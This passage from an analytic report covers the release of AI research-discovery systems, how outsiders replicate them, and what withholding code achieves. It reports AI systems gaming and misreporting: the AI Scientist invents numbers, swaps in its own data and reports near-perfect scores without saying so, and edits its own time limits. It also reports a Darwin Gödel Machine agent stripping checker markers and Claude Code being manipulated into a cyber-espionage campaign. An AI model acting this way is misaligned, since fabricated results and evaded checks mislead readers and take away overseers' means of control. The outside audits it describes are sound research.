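The same question of attribution arises in a more serious case cited by Provatas and colleagues. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what it described as the first reported cyber-espionage campaign organised by AI. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into carrying out much of the intrusion with limited human involvement. This is strong evidence that people will misuse capable agents. But Claude Code is a general programming tool, so the case is not evidence against releasing the AI Scientist, ADAS, the Darwin Gödel Machine or ShinkaEvolve.

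A case would count against one of those releases if investigators found its code on an attacker's computer, or if a model company found its prompts in an attacker's account. Even then, the marginal risk of the release might be small. An attacker who used ShinkaEvolve to improve a malicious program would have gained little from it if a chatbot could have done the job with an extra afternoon of work. The finding would be more serious if the attack needed thousands of scored attempts and no other available software could run them.

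The method itself can be used for harm. Gottweis and colleagues note that researchers have used automated search, including evolutionary methods, to find inputs that get past language models' safety measures. This research shows what an attacker could do and also helps developers fix their models. It does not depend on any of the seven systems.

Model companies may have the best evidence about how people use the open scaffolds. The AI Scientist's public prompts contain long, distinctive passages. Anthropic or OpenAI could search its records for those passages, estimate how many accounts run the software, and check a sample for harmful projects. The count would miss users who rewrite the prompts or run open-weight models, but the search would still be more informative than waiting for victims or journalists to identify the tool.

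### How much a lack of reports would show

For a case of misuse to become public, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the software and publish the finding. The chance of a public report is roughly the product of the three probabilities:

P(report) = P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(published).

Harmful uses of a downloaded scaffold are unlikely to be publicly linked to it. If people noticed half of all harmful cases, traced one in twenty of those to the scaffold and published 80% of the traced cases, only 2% of all cases would become public. If ten cases occurred, there would be an 82% chance that none became public.

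A host that keeps good logs can trace misuse much more often. Suppose it also notices half of all cases, but traces 80% of those and publishes half of the ones it traces. Then 20% of cases become public, and the chance that none of ten cases becomes public falls to 11%. A lack of reports from such a host would be fairly good evidence that serious misuse was rare.

The advantage disappears if the host keeps its findings private. If it published only one traced case in twenty, the proportion of cases made public would fall to 2%, the same as for the download. Hosts have commercial reasons to stay silent, since reporting misuse can alarm customers and attract regulators. But reporting also shows that their monitoring works and warns other companies about the attackers.

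Google can probably detect misuse of Co-Scientist more easily than misuse of AlphaEvolve, because it receives Co-Scientist users' research goals but need not see an AlphaEvolve customer's evaluator. The lack of reported AlphaEvolve misuse is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than the same lack of reports for Co-Scientist.

A host could make an absence of reported misuse more informative by regularly publishing totals, including the number of goals it rejected, accounts it closed and serious cases it referred to the authorities. A total of zero serious cases would be informative if the host also said how many projects people had examined. The developers of open scaffolds cannot produce such totals because they do not know who has the code.

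## Replication: what outsiders could check or rebuild

Outside researchers can gather their own evidence about a discovery system in three ways. They can check whether a finished output, such as a packing or a drug, is correct without using the system that produced it. They can rerun the developer's own software, on the same problem or a new one, to test whether the system works as described. Or they can rebuild the system by writing new software from the published description, which tests whether the description is complete. A rebuild also shows how long a developer can keep a capability to itself by withholding code.

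| What the developer releases | Checking a result | Rerunning the system | Rebuilding the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Only for results printed in full | Impossible | Possible, with guesswork about missing details |
| Pseudocode and prompts | No easier than with the paper | Impossible | Easier |
| Results with verification code | Quick and cheap | Impossible | No help with the method |
| Logs of each run | Readers can also see how the system reached the result | Impossible, but readers can follow the original run | Some help |
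| Hosted service | Possible for results the user obtains | Possible, on whatever version the host offers | Provides a standard for comparison |
| Source code | Possible if the results are also public | Possible while a suitable base model is available | Unnecessary, since anyone can copy it |

### Rerunning the AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version of the AI Scientist and knew of no earlier systematic test by outsiders. A third-year computer science student did the practical work. Installing the software took about five hours, and writing a template took another fifteen. The team chose the modest topic of reducing the energy used by recommender systems, programs that predict which films or products a person will like. The team supplied two ideas, and the AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, added ten.

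The AI Scientist judged all twelve ideas to be new, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique, and the team's own two ideas, which the team knew were not new. It checks novelty by sending keywords to Semantic Scholar and reading the abstracts of up to ten papers per search, though it had rejected a few ideas in the team's earlier trials. Readers have even less information about many other systems, since Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 working systems in their survey reported any method of checking novelty.

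Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of those that ran were wrong. One was meant to save energy when testing a model on different portions of the data by varying the number of portions between two and five. The program always used two and never ran the standard method for comparison. The finished paper reported better predictions, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the technique can save energy but not improve accuracy. Another paper claimed success because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although the program used more memory.

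The AI Scientist wrote seven papers, with a median of five references each. Four of the papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. The model calls cost $42, or $6 per paper, and people spent about three and a half hours on each paper, not counting installation. Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline, but consider the speed and price remarkable.

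Twelve ideas on one small dataset cannot establish a general failure rate. With five failures out of twelve, the usual 95% interval is about 15% to 72%. The result fits the developers' own totals, in which 616 ideas led to 290 papers. The developers had also admitted that the system invented results. The outside test added a count of the papers that contained false numbers, and evidence that the novelty check could fail badly in a field the developers had not chosen.

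The Automated Reviewer looked lenient in the developers' figures but strict in this test. Beel and colleagues gave it ten papers by human authors, five of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine, including at least four of the accepted ones. The developers' later figures imply that their reviewer accepts about 83% of good papers, and such a reviewer would reject four or more out of five in fewer than 1% of tests. The two groups probably tested reviewers that behaved differently. Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o and modified the software to read human papers, while Sakana AI combined five reviews into each decision. An editor who installs the reviewer therefore needs to test that copy, which could be too lenient or too strict.

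### Hidden faults in the second version

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for faults that a reader of the finished paper would probably miss. They tested the AI Scientist's second version and Agent Laboratory, another open system. They invented a task so that no base model could have seen the answers during training. It used strings of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined which strings were correct.

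In one test, the AI Scientist had to choose four of twenty datasets on which to evaluate its method. Testing mostly on easy datasets makes a method look better than it is. When the instructions included the best previous score for each dataset, 47% of the system's choices came from the easiest fifth. Without those scores, the proportion fell to 18%, about what random choice would produce.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the AI Scientist cheated with the test data. They deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that didn't cheat should not have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In twenty runs, they found no case in which the AI Scientist trained on the test data. But in five runs it used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%. The finished papers sometimes did not mention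 the substitution.

The most serious fault was in how the system selects which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues gave its selection step five candidate projects. At first, the project with the best training results also had the best test score, and the system chose it 82% of the time. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. The system chose that project in 49% of 200 trials, having never chosen it before the reversal.

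Choosing by test score inflates the published result because the winner is partly the luckiest candidate. If five equally good methods have independent random errors, the best score will exceed their true accuracy by about

1.16 × √(a(1 − a)/n),

where a is the true accuracy and n is the number of test examples. With a true accuracy of 70% and 100 examples, the inflation is about five percentage points. With 10,000 examples, it is only half a point. The fault therefore matters most in small studies, which are also the cheapest to automate.

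Open code made this experiment possible, because the researchers could feed altered results directly into the selection step. A customer of a hosted service can't usually do that. But even with open code, outsiders can't repeat the developer's runs exactly once a company withdraws the original model. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second version's default model for writing code. Luo and colleagues replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini.

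Luo and colleagues also measured how much evidence an auditor needs. They assembled 200 projects for each of four kinds of fault, half with the fault and half without, and asked a Gemini model to tell them apart. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the run's logs and the experiment code. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faults, up from 47%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, down from 44%. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, so naturally occurring ones might be harder to find.

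Even the better auditor would make many mistakes at a real conference. Suppose 20 of 100 submissions contain a fault. The auditor would flag about 16 of these and 24 of the 80 sound ones, so only 40% of its warnings would be correct. The warnings could help an editor decide which papers need a closer look, but they would be a poor basis for automatic rejection.

The logs and experiment code used in this test are separate from the scaffold's source code, so a company could attach them to every paper and still keep its scaffold private. Comparisons between systems need the same records. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, a 2026 benchmark, uses automated review to compare both versions of the AI Scientist with other systems. Such rankings would not reflect many of these faults if the reviewing models were given only the finished papers.

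### The dispute over templates

Sakana AI's report on the second version claimed that it "eliminates the reliance on human-authored code templates". The blogger lovkush disputed this in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* within days of the code's release. Lovkush, who had been using the first version, found that the second version's instructions for generating ideas still told the model to start "from the provided codebase", and that the software inserted that code into the prompt.

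However, a template for the first version dealt with one question, while the files supplied for the second contained general code for loading data and training a neural network, which could serve as a starting point for many questions. lovkush concluded that the claim was literally false but that the system did have more freedom, and acknowledged having only skimmed the paper and code.

That is a reasonable reading of the April 2025 release. "Reduces the reliance on templates" would have been more accurate than "eliminates". Later users could describe a topic in a text file, and Luo and colleagues added only a short script for loading their data. Because the code was open, one reader could find the relevant instruction in a few days without asking Sakana AI for access.

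In the repository, Sakana AI warns that the second version does not necessarily write better papers than the first. As lovkush points out, neither the original announcement nor the technical report contains this warning.

The later work fixed some of the faults that Beel and colleagues found. The second version depends less on templates and uses a model that can inspect figures, but Luo and colleagues found undisclosed changes to data and biased selection in it. They did not retest the novelty check. In its 2026 announcement of the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI still lists naive ideas, weak methodological rigour, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures among the system's limitations, and does not respond to either outside study. The best papers improved, and one scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, but a user still could not trust any given paper without checking it.

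### Checking AlphaEvolve's results without AlphaEvolve

Outsiders could not run AlphaEvolve in 2025, but they could check many of its mathematical results. For the first AlphaEvolve paper, Google DeepMind applied the system to more than 50 problems and reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. The company put the new results in a public notebook.

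One result that outsiders can check is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. To check the new method, a reader expands its 48 products and confirms that they combine into the correct answer. This means checking 4,096 equations, which takes a computer less than a second. The check proves that the method is correct, regardless of who found it or how many attempts they made. Checking the claim that nobody had improved on Strassen in this setting for 56 years requires a search of the literature.

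Georgiev and colleagues extended the work to 67 problems. They reported that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Their public repository of problems remains in use. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites it as it stood on 11 July 2026.

Some results were more than a single number, and mathematicians can judge them by ordinary means. For one problem about geometric sets, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, another Google system, Deep Think, proved that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a language a computer can check. Two other constructions inspired further papers by Terence Tao, who co-wrote the study.

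Georgiev and colleagues' claims about the process are harder to check. They report that setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours, and that AlphaEvolve could work on many problems without extensive expert supervision. Outsiders can't confirm either claim from the finished constructions. The team expected outsiders to be able to reproduce its results with enough experiments, although each search involves chance. Google Cloud customers can now try, but they will be using the current service, not the original system, which ran on Gemini 2.0 models. A customer may get a different result because Google has changed the models or the search software.

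Outsiders cannot check Google's reported savings in the same way. To confirm that AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, an auditor would need Google's workloads and an estimate of what the old scheduling method would have achieved on them. A complete copy of the new scheduling program would not provide either.

Outsiders can at least check whether Google's figures are consistent. Google reported that a 23% improvement in one component cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Both figures can be true if that component took up roughly 4% to 5% of the training time, which seems plausible. But consistency is much weaker evidence than an audit, and Google had a commercial interest in the result. An outside firm could examine the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its conclusion.

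### Co-Scientist's findings and its part in them

Other laboratories can check Co-Scientist's biological findings without Google's help. For example, they could retest the five leukaemia drugs on the same kinds of cells. This would show whether the drugs have the reported effect, but not how much Co-Scientist contributed to choosing them.

Scientists wrote the research goal for that study and oncologists chose which of the system's candidates to test, so their skill may explain part of the success. Three successes in five are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In a better test of Co-Scientist's contribution, similar experts would choose five drugs from a list prepared without it, and a laboratory would test both sets of drugs without knowing which was which.

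To support a claim that the system found an idea unaided, Google would need to release the exact research goal, the papers the system retrieved, all the hypotheses it generated and every human edit. Readers would also want to know whether an earlier paper contained part of the answer.

Researchers with access to the hosted version can now run Co-Scientist on their own questions. Repeating one of Google's original questions would be less informative, because the published answer is now part of the literature the system searches. A better test would use an unpublished laboratory result and a goal written by someone who does not know that result.

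A team could also rebuild Co-Scientist from its pseudocode and prompts, but would struggle to tell whether the rebuild worked as well as the original. Teams that rebuild AlphaEvolve can compare scores on the same problem, but research hypotheses have no such score, and Co-Scientist's Elo ratings only rank its own hypotheses against one another. Experts would have to judge hypotheses from the original and the rebuild without knowing which system produced them, or laboratories would have to test them.

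Google DeepMind had published pseudocode in place of code before. In May 2024, *Nature* accepted this for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Many scientists objected, and the company released the code for academic use that November. People rebuilding AlphaFold 3 had an easier task in one respect, because they could check predictions against structures that laboratories had measured.

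### Rebuilding AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve paper contained enough detail for others to start work immediately. Sharma (2025) says in *OpenEvolve* that he and his colleagues decided to replicate the system after reading the paper. Lange and colleagues cite it as the source of several parts of ShinkaEvolve, including the format for proposing edits and the markers that show which code the model may change. They also added features of their own, including a check that rejects new programs too similar to those already in the pool, to avoid spending time on near-copies.

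These systems are easiest to compare on the 26-circle problem. The table lists the total radius each one reached and the earlier record.

| System | Date | Model and search | Total radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | 2012 | No language model | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash; searches typically need thousands of candidates | 2.635862 |
| OpenEvolve | By 19 June 2025 | Two stages, with manual changes to the prompts | About 2.6343 |
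| ShinkaEvolve | September 2025 | Several models; 150 candidates | 2.635982 |
| AlphaEvolve, later result | By January 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | 2.635983 |
| TTT-Discover | January 2026 | Qwen3-8B, trained further during the search | 2.635983 |

The scores for AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and TTT-Discover come from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which introduced TTT-Discover. Its score for ShinkaEvolve is slightly lower than the 2.635983283 in *ThetaEvolve*, probably because the 2026 paper allows no overlap between circles. The OpenEvolve score is calculated from a report by the blogger alfredclwong (2025) that OpenEvolve reached 99.94% of AlphaEvolve's score.

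That percentage overstates how close OpenEvolve came. The 2012 record was already 99.93% of AlphaEvolve's score, so OpenEvolve had achieved only about a seventh of AlphaEvolve's improvement over that record, and rounding makes even that fraction uncertain. According to its current package page, OpenEvolve matches the published result after 460 generations. The system may have improved since June 2025, or the page may count a small shortfall as a match. OpenEvolve's evaluator also tolerates an overlap of one millionth, according to *ThetaEvolve*, whereas AlphaEvolve's allows none.

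ShinkaEvolve was the first open system in the table to beat AlphaEvolve's original score. Its 150 candidates can't be fairly compared with the thousands that AlphaEvolve typically needs, because people had already done part of the search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) prints ShinkaEvolve's default instructions for this problem, which give 2.635 as the best known result, suggest placing larger circles near the centre, and name suitable optimisation methods in a standard software library. The same study ran ShinkaEvolve three times with these instructions and three times with minimal guidance, and found that such knowledge significantly affects how many candidates a search needs.

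The systems also converged on similar methods. Sharma shows how OpenEvolve's program began with rings of circles, switched to rows, and eventually passed the problem to a standard optimisation routine. ShinkaEvolve's best program and TTT-Discover's programs use the same routine. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) ask whether the language model was needed at all, and in a footnote they call OpenEvolve's choice of this routine curious.

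Berthold and colleagues wrote several packing problems as equations and gave them to general-purpose solvers. For circles in a square, the solver maximises the sum of the radii rᵢ, subject to

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²,

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the centre of circle i. The first two conditions keep each circle inside the square, and the third prevents any two from overlapping. With 26 circles there are 78 unknowns and 325 pairs to check. A typical run took a little over four hours on one processor core. The team reports that this approach improved some of AlphaEvolve's packing results. One of the solvers is a commercial product made by the lead author's employer, but the other is open source, and the team published its models and solutions for others to check.

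This finding weakens the case that AlphaEvolve's private code gave Google a unique capability, at least for packing. Georgiev and colleagues had acknowledged that experts could probably match some of its improvements with traditional methods. They saw its main advantage as working on many problems with little preparation for each.

Later matches on the 26-circle problem are weaker evidence of a successful rebuild because the answers are now public. *EvoDuet* (2026) combines program search with web search, and one of its logs shows the system searching for the coordinates of the record packing and finding *ThetaEvolve*'s code repository. The best programs may also be in a new base model's training data. The problem is still in use. *ExpEvolve* (2026), for example, includes a version in which the evolved program chooses only the centres and a conventional solver calculates the best radii. A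 problem whose solution is still private would provide more convincing evidence of a successful rebuild.

Results on other problems are more mixed. *CodeEvolve* reports that its open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and fell short on the other four. Because this comparison used published scores, the two systems may have had different amounts of computing. *CodeEvolve* also reports that its system did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems under matched conditions.

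By 2026, one person could build a capable discovery system. Ganesan spent about $180 on model calls for his first fourteen problems and reports four improvements on published results in quantum information. Each problem needed between a few and about fifteen proposals, because an agent could work for up to an hour on each proposal. The $180 doesn't include the considerable expert work Ganesan did himself in choosing the problems and writing the evaluators.

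### How much time withholding bought

Google released the AlphaEvolve paper on 14 May 2025, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. ShinkaEvolve appeared in September, so keeping AlphaEvolve's code private delayed an open-source match on the 26-circle problem by about four months. Google took 421 days, or almost fourteen months, to put AlphaEvolve on general sale. For most of that time, people without an invitation could download a system that beat AlphaEvolve's original result on this problem.

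The delay was shorter for people who would accept a weaker system, since OpenEvolve was available within 36 days, though it had barely passed the old record. People who wanted to avoid commercial models had to wait longer. TTT-Discover matched the best score with an open-weight model by January 2026, about eight months after Google's announcement. The true delay may have been shorter, because *CodeEvolve* had run the problem on an open-weight model in October 2025. The date matters for misuse because model companies cannot screen what people do with open-weight models on private hardware.

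These delays allow a rough estimate of what withholding achieves. If it postpones access by L months, and access would add an average of h units of harm per month, then

harm averted ≈ h × L.

If open access would have led to five additional harmful incidents a month, a four-month delay would avert about twenty.

The estimate is too low when the rebuild is weaker than the original. Suppose the rebuild allows only a fraction q of the harm, and consider a period of T months. The total averted becomes

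hL + (1 − q)h(T − L).

With q = 0.8 and T = 24, the same delay averts about forty incidents, because the weaker system, once it appears, continues to prevent one incident per month. The estimate is also too low if defenders use the delay to prepare, because less harm then occurs in each later month.

It can be too high when harm grows over time. A delay removes the first months of open access, when the base models are weakest and few people know how to use the system. If harm starts at two incidents a month and rises by one each month, a four-month delay averts 14 incidents, while the last month of the second year alone has 25.

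Circle packing may also be a poor guide to L for dangerous uses. Thousands of people can work on it openly, its evaluator takes a few lines of code, and a new record brings publicity. A harmful application might need a specialised evaluator that few people could write, which would lengthen the delay whether or not the scaffold was public. The delay might be shorter for skilled attackers who already have a good evaluator, because they could manage with a crude version of the search.

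Google also shortened the delay by publishing a detailed paper. The paper prompted Sharma's project, and ShinkaEvolve borrowed from it. If Google had published only the mathematical results, other teams would have had to work out more of the method themselves. They might still have done so fairly quickly, since Google had already described FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, and others had rebuilt it.

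Withholding code postpones benefits as well as harm. If open access would bring b units of benefit each month, measured on the same scale as the harm h, a complete delay of L months has a net value of about (h − b)L. For AlphaEvolve, the lost benefits probably included outside tests like those that exposed the AI Scientist's faults. Researchers could inspect ShinkaEvolve's instructions and question its claim of 150 candidates, but they could not examine AlphaEvolve's search in comparable detail.

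## Whether openness matched the risks disclosed

If developers based their release decisions on the risks they disclosed, those who reported more serious risks should have released less of their systems. They should also have widened access only after reducing a risk they had named. The table gives the evidence on both points from the seven systems in the release record and from Robin, a biology system made by the research organisation FutureHouse.

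| System | Risk disclosed | Form of release | Safeguards for an outside user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | Misbehaviour while running; a flood of papers; a hypothetical laboratory accident | Downloadable code | Advice to use a container, but little sandboxing in the code |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | Much the same, in the 2026 paper on both versions | Downloadable code | The same advice, and probably a licence clause on AI authorship |
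| ADAS | General concern about powerful agent search | Downloadable code | None that the developers can enforce |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Misbehaviour while running | Downloadable code | Default sandboxing, according to the release plan |
| ShinkaEvolve | Little or none | Downloadable code | None that the developers can enforce |
| AlphaEvolve | Exploitable evaluators, in a later research study | Paid hosted service | Google can close accounts, but customers provide the sandbox |
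| Co-Scientist | Dual use | Hosted service, with public prompts and pseudocode | Reviews, classifiers and logs, all on Google's servers |
| Robin | Unclear | Downloadable code that calls hosted agents | FutureHouse controls access to the hosted agents |

### Developers who reported misbehaviour

The AI Scientist's developers reported that it started runaway processes and edited its time limits, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers reported that an agent removed the markers their checker relied on. Both teams published their code. Google disclosed little such misbehaviour when it introduced AlphaEvolve, and kept the code private. In this comparison, the developers who reported more misbehaviour released more, the opposite of what we would expect if greater disclosed risk led to tighter restrictions.

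The AI Scientist is the clearest mismatch between openness and disclosed risk. In the post announcing the code's release, Sakana AI also warned that the software could harm people who had never used it, by overloading reviewers or causing a laboratory accident.

But disclosures are an imperfect measure of risk, because researchers who publish their code have good reason to describe failures that other people may find anyway. Researchers in the habit of publishing could therefore report many failures and release their code, even if nobody weighed those failures when deciding whether to release it.

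Developers may also have responded to disclosed risks by changing the terms of a release without making it less open. The Darwin Gödel Machine's planned default sandboxing addresses accidents during a run, and the probable disclosure clause in Sakana AI's later licence addresses the company's warning about machine-written papers. Both are signs that the developers took the risks into account.

### How Google widened access to Co-Scientist

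Access to Co-Scientist matched the disclosed risks more closely. Google identified dual use as a concern, gave selected testers access, commissioned evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and added classifiers before offering the system to individual researchers.

Google DeepMind also held some capabilities back. Individuals get an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, while Co-Scientist's use of AlphaFold and similar specialised models is being tested only in selected research collaborations. A developer worried about misuse might well limit its most powerful combination of tools to partners it knows, but developers also test features on small groups simply because they are unfinished.

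The same sequence could also fit an ordinary product launch. Google Cloud helped develop the tool, previewed a business version with organisations including Daiichi Sankyo and Bayer Crop Science, and plans to admit more business customers. The case that risk was the deciding factor would be stronger if Google had announced in February 2025 which evaluation results would keep Co-Scientist restricted, because outsiders could then have judged whether the system passed. Google also published the prompts and pseudocode fifteen months before it opened the service to individuals, so part of the release came before the evaluations.

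Google's restrictions on access to Co-Scientist may also have reduced risk less than they seem to. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with those of ordinary reasoning models on 15 biomedical goals. Co-Scientist eventually scored well above all of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download, were competitive and needed far less computing. The scores were Co-Scientist's own Elo ratings, which may not reflect the quality of a hypothesis, but they suggest that someone without access to Google's system could get part of its benefit from a free model.

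### Robin, a similar system with public code

*Nature* published papers on Robin and Co-Scientist on 19 May 2026. Both systems use cooperating agents to propose treatments for scientists to test. The preprint *Robin* (2025) describes a system that starts with the name of a disease, generates hypotheses and selects drug candidates. After a laboratory tests the candidates, Robin analyses the raw data and revises its hypotheses. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on both papers, Robin suggested a drug that nobody had previously proposed for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

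Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) announced Robin on 20 May 2025 in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, and promised to release its code, data and "full agent trajectories" (records of the steps the agents took) a week later. FutureHouse's updated announcement (2025) links to the public code, but that code depends on other agents that run on FutureHouse's servers. The table combines the press release's account of the base models with the installation instructions in FutureHouse's *Robin*.

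| Part of Robin | Its job | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating code | Generates hypotheses and experiments, and calls the other parts | A download |
| Crow and Falcon | Search and summarise scientific literature | A key from FutureHouse |
| Finch | Analyses experimental data | Separate approval from FutureHouse |
| Base models (OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in the published work) | Supply the reasoning | An account with a model company |

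The instructions describe Finch as part of a closed beta. *Robin (FutureHouse)*, an entry in a catalogue of research systems, instead lists the data analysis as needing FutureHouse's commercial Edison platform, so the terms may have changed. The entry also describes the hypothesis and experiment modules as usable on their own. They run without Finch, but according to the instructions they still need a key to Crow and Falcon.

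FutureHouse publishes the code that directs Robin's work but hosts the specialised agents itself, which is roughly the opposite of AlphaEvolve's arrangement. A programmer could replace those agents with other software, though with some loss of quality.

In its announcement of the platform, FutureHouse gives a practical reason for hosting, explaining that scientists find it very difficult to maintain their own agents. Hosting still gives the organisation some control over misuse, since it can refuse or withdraw a key.

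It is unclear whether FutureHouse tested Robin for misuse before publishing the code, so Robin is not a clear case of a developer disclosing a dual-use risk and ignoring it. But FutureHouse and Google made different choices about releasing similar biology systems. If Google was right to be cautious about Co-Scientist, Robin probably deserved similar caution, since it also interprets laboratory results.

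Recent evidence gives some support for caution about both Co-Scientist and Robin. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews studies of how much language models help people with biological tasks. In a randomised study of 153 people, mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks related to making viruses. A 2026 study of work done entirely on computers found that novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Co-Scientist and Robin do the computer-based part of research, where the measured help is greater. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis according to which the laboratory obstacles are overstated, so the risk may extend beyond computer-based work.

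### AlphaEvolve's sale without a risk statement

Google DeepMind's announcement of wider access to Co-Scientist includes a paragraph on safety evaluations. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius did not mention misuse, safety tests or forbidden uses when they announced AlphaEvolve's general sale 51 days later. The closest their post comes to a caution is a remark by the director of engineering at JetBrains, a software company and customer, that engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

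Google may have assessed AlphaEvolve privately, and its general terms for cloud customers may forbid harmful uses, but outsiders could not learn from either which risks the company considered before it dropped the invitation requirement. The second half of the test requires that access widen only after a named risk has fallen, so a developer cannot meet it without naming a risk.

For many customers, a warning about misuse would have had little value. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to shorten warehouse routes by 10.4%, an application that is hard to use dangerously. Other uses are closer to the subjects that led Google to evaluate Co-Scientist. Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, used AlphaEvolve to speed up molecular simulations and expects its customers to screen candidates "in days rather than months".

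Faster screening could help someone looking for poisons as well as medicines. Chan and colleagues note that when researchers reversed the objective of a drug-design model in the 2022 case, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. AlphaEvolve's customers could make the same change in their own evaluators without Google seeing it. A skilled chemist might not need AlphaEvolve for this, and the added risk may be small, but Google could have explained that judgment in a paragraph.

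### Risk to the user and risk to others

The pattern of releases is easier to defend when judged by who would suffer the harm. Misbehaviour during a run mainly affects the person running the software. If the AI Scientist fills a disk or wastes money on model calls, its user bears the loss and has the motive and means to prevent it. A person who uses a biology system to design a weapon intends to harm people who never agreed to the risk. A developer could therefore publish the AI Scientist and restrict Co-Scientist on the same principle.

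Suppose 1,000 people run an open scaffold and lose an average of $200 each to crashes and wasted computing. They lose $200,000 in total, but they read the warnings and presumably expected to gain more than they lost. A single serious attack could cost far more and give its victims nothing in return. Counting incidents would make the open scaffold look much worse, but a sensible developer would worry more about the attack.

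This also helps explain why open projects describe their failures in such detail. Disclosing a risk to users helps protect them, because a careful person who reads about runaway processes can set a limit on them. With dual-use risks, a detailed account may give an attacker ideas. Developers with a consistent policy might therefore publish both the code and the failures when the risk is to users, and be more guarded about both when the risk is dual use.

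The defence works best for software that runs in isolation, but discovery systems rarely do, since most call language models over the internet. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the misbehaviour began inside an OpenAI evaluation but harmed another company.

Shared computers cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a student runs a scaffold on a university cluster and it starts copies of itself, jobs slow down or fail for other users who never accepted the risk. The developer could reasonably argue that the university should set limits on its cluster, though a small laboratory may not have anyone who knows how.

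Laboratory robots add a risk of physical harm. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. The experiments went as planned, but they make Sakana AI's accident scenario less remote than it was in 2024. An error in such a script could endanger laboratory staff or others nearby, even if the user had a harmless goal.

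False results can also harm people who never ran the software. When the AI Scientist produces made-up numbers, its user may notice and discard the paper. If the user publishes it, reviewers lose time and readers may rely on a false claim. The main risk Sakana AI expected from its release was a flood of weak papers, which would harm almost entirely people other than the software's users.

The distinction between users and others therefore gives good support to releasing the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran in an isolated sandbox, and probably to releasing ADAS, but less support to releasing the AI Scientist. It does not explain why Google kept AlphaEvolve's code private, because Google had not publicly identified a serious danger to others from that system.

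### Rival explanations

Commercial interest explains AlphaEvolve's restricted access better than disclosed risk does, because Google sells access to the system's search engine. The same motive could explain why Google hosts Co-Scientist and why part of Robin requires a commercial platform. But commercial interest can also favour openness. Sakana AI, also a company, released ShinkaEvolve under a licence that lets competitors sell products based on it. Free software can attract publicity, recruits and future customers, so explaining a release decision by commercial motives requires evidence of what the company expected to gain.

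Academic norms are a good explanation for the open releases. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed had public code, so the AI Scientist's developers may have done what most of their colleagues do. But Google kept Co-Scientist's code private even though the paper has authors from Stanford, Imperial College London and Houston Methodist. The norms of the organisation that controls the code may matter more than the affiliations on the paper.

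Ownership of the base model could also affect the choice between open release and restricted access. Google owns Gemini, so a hosted scaffold earns it money from both the model and the search, and discourages customers from switching to a competitor. Sakana AI and FutureHouse built their systems around other companies' models and could not control access to those models in the same way. Google could still have published a scaffold that works especially well with Gemini and earned money from the extra model calls, so owning the model did not require it to keep the scaffold closed.

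The eight cases are not enough to tell these explanations apart because the factors behind them vary together. Both fully hosted systems come from Google, which sells cloud services and owns its base model. None of the other developers does both. The timing is also ambiguous, since Google widened access to both systems within two months but publicly described misuse evaluations for only one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the decisions were independent. Leave out Robin, which is partly hosted, and seven systems remain, of which five are downloadable and two are hosted. If chance alone determined which two were hosted, the probability that both would be Google's is

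1 / (7 × 6 / 2) = 1/21, or about 5%.

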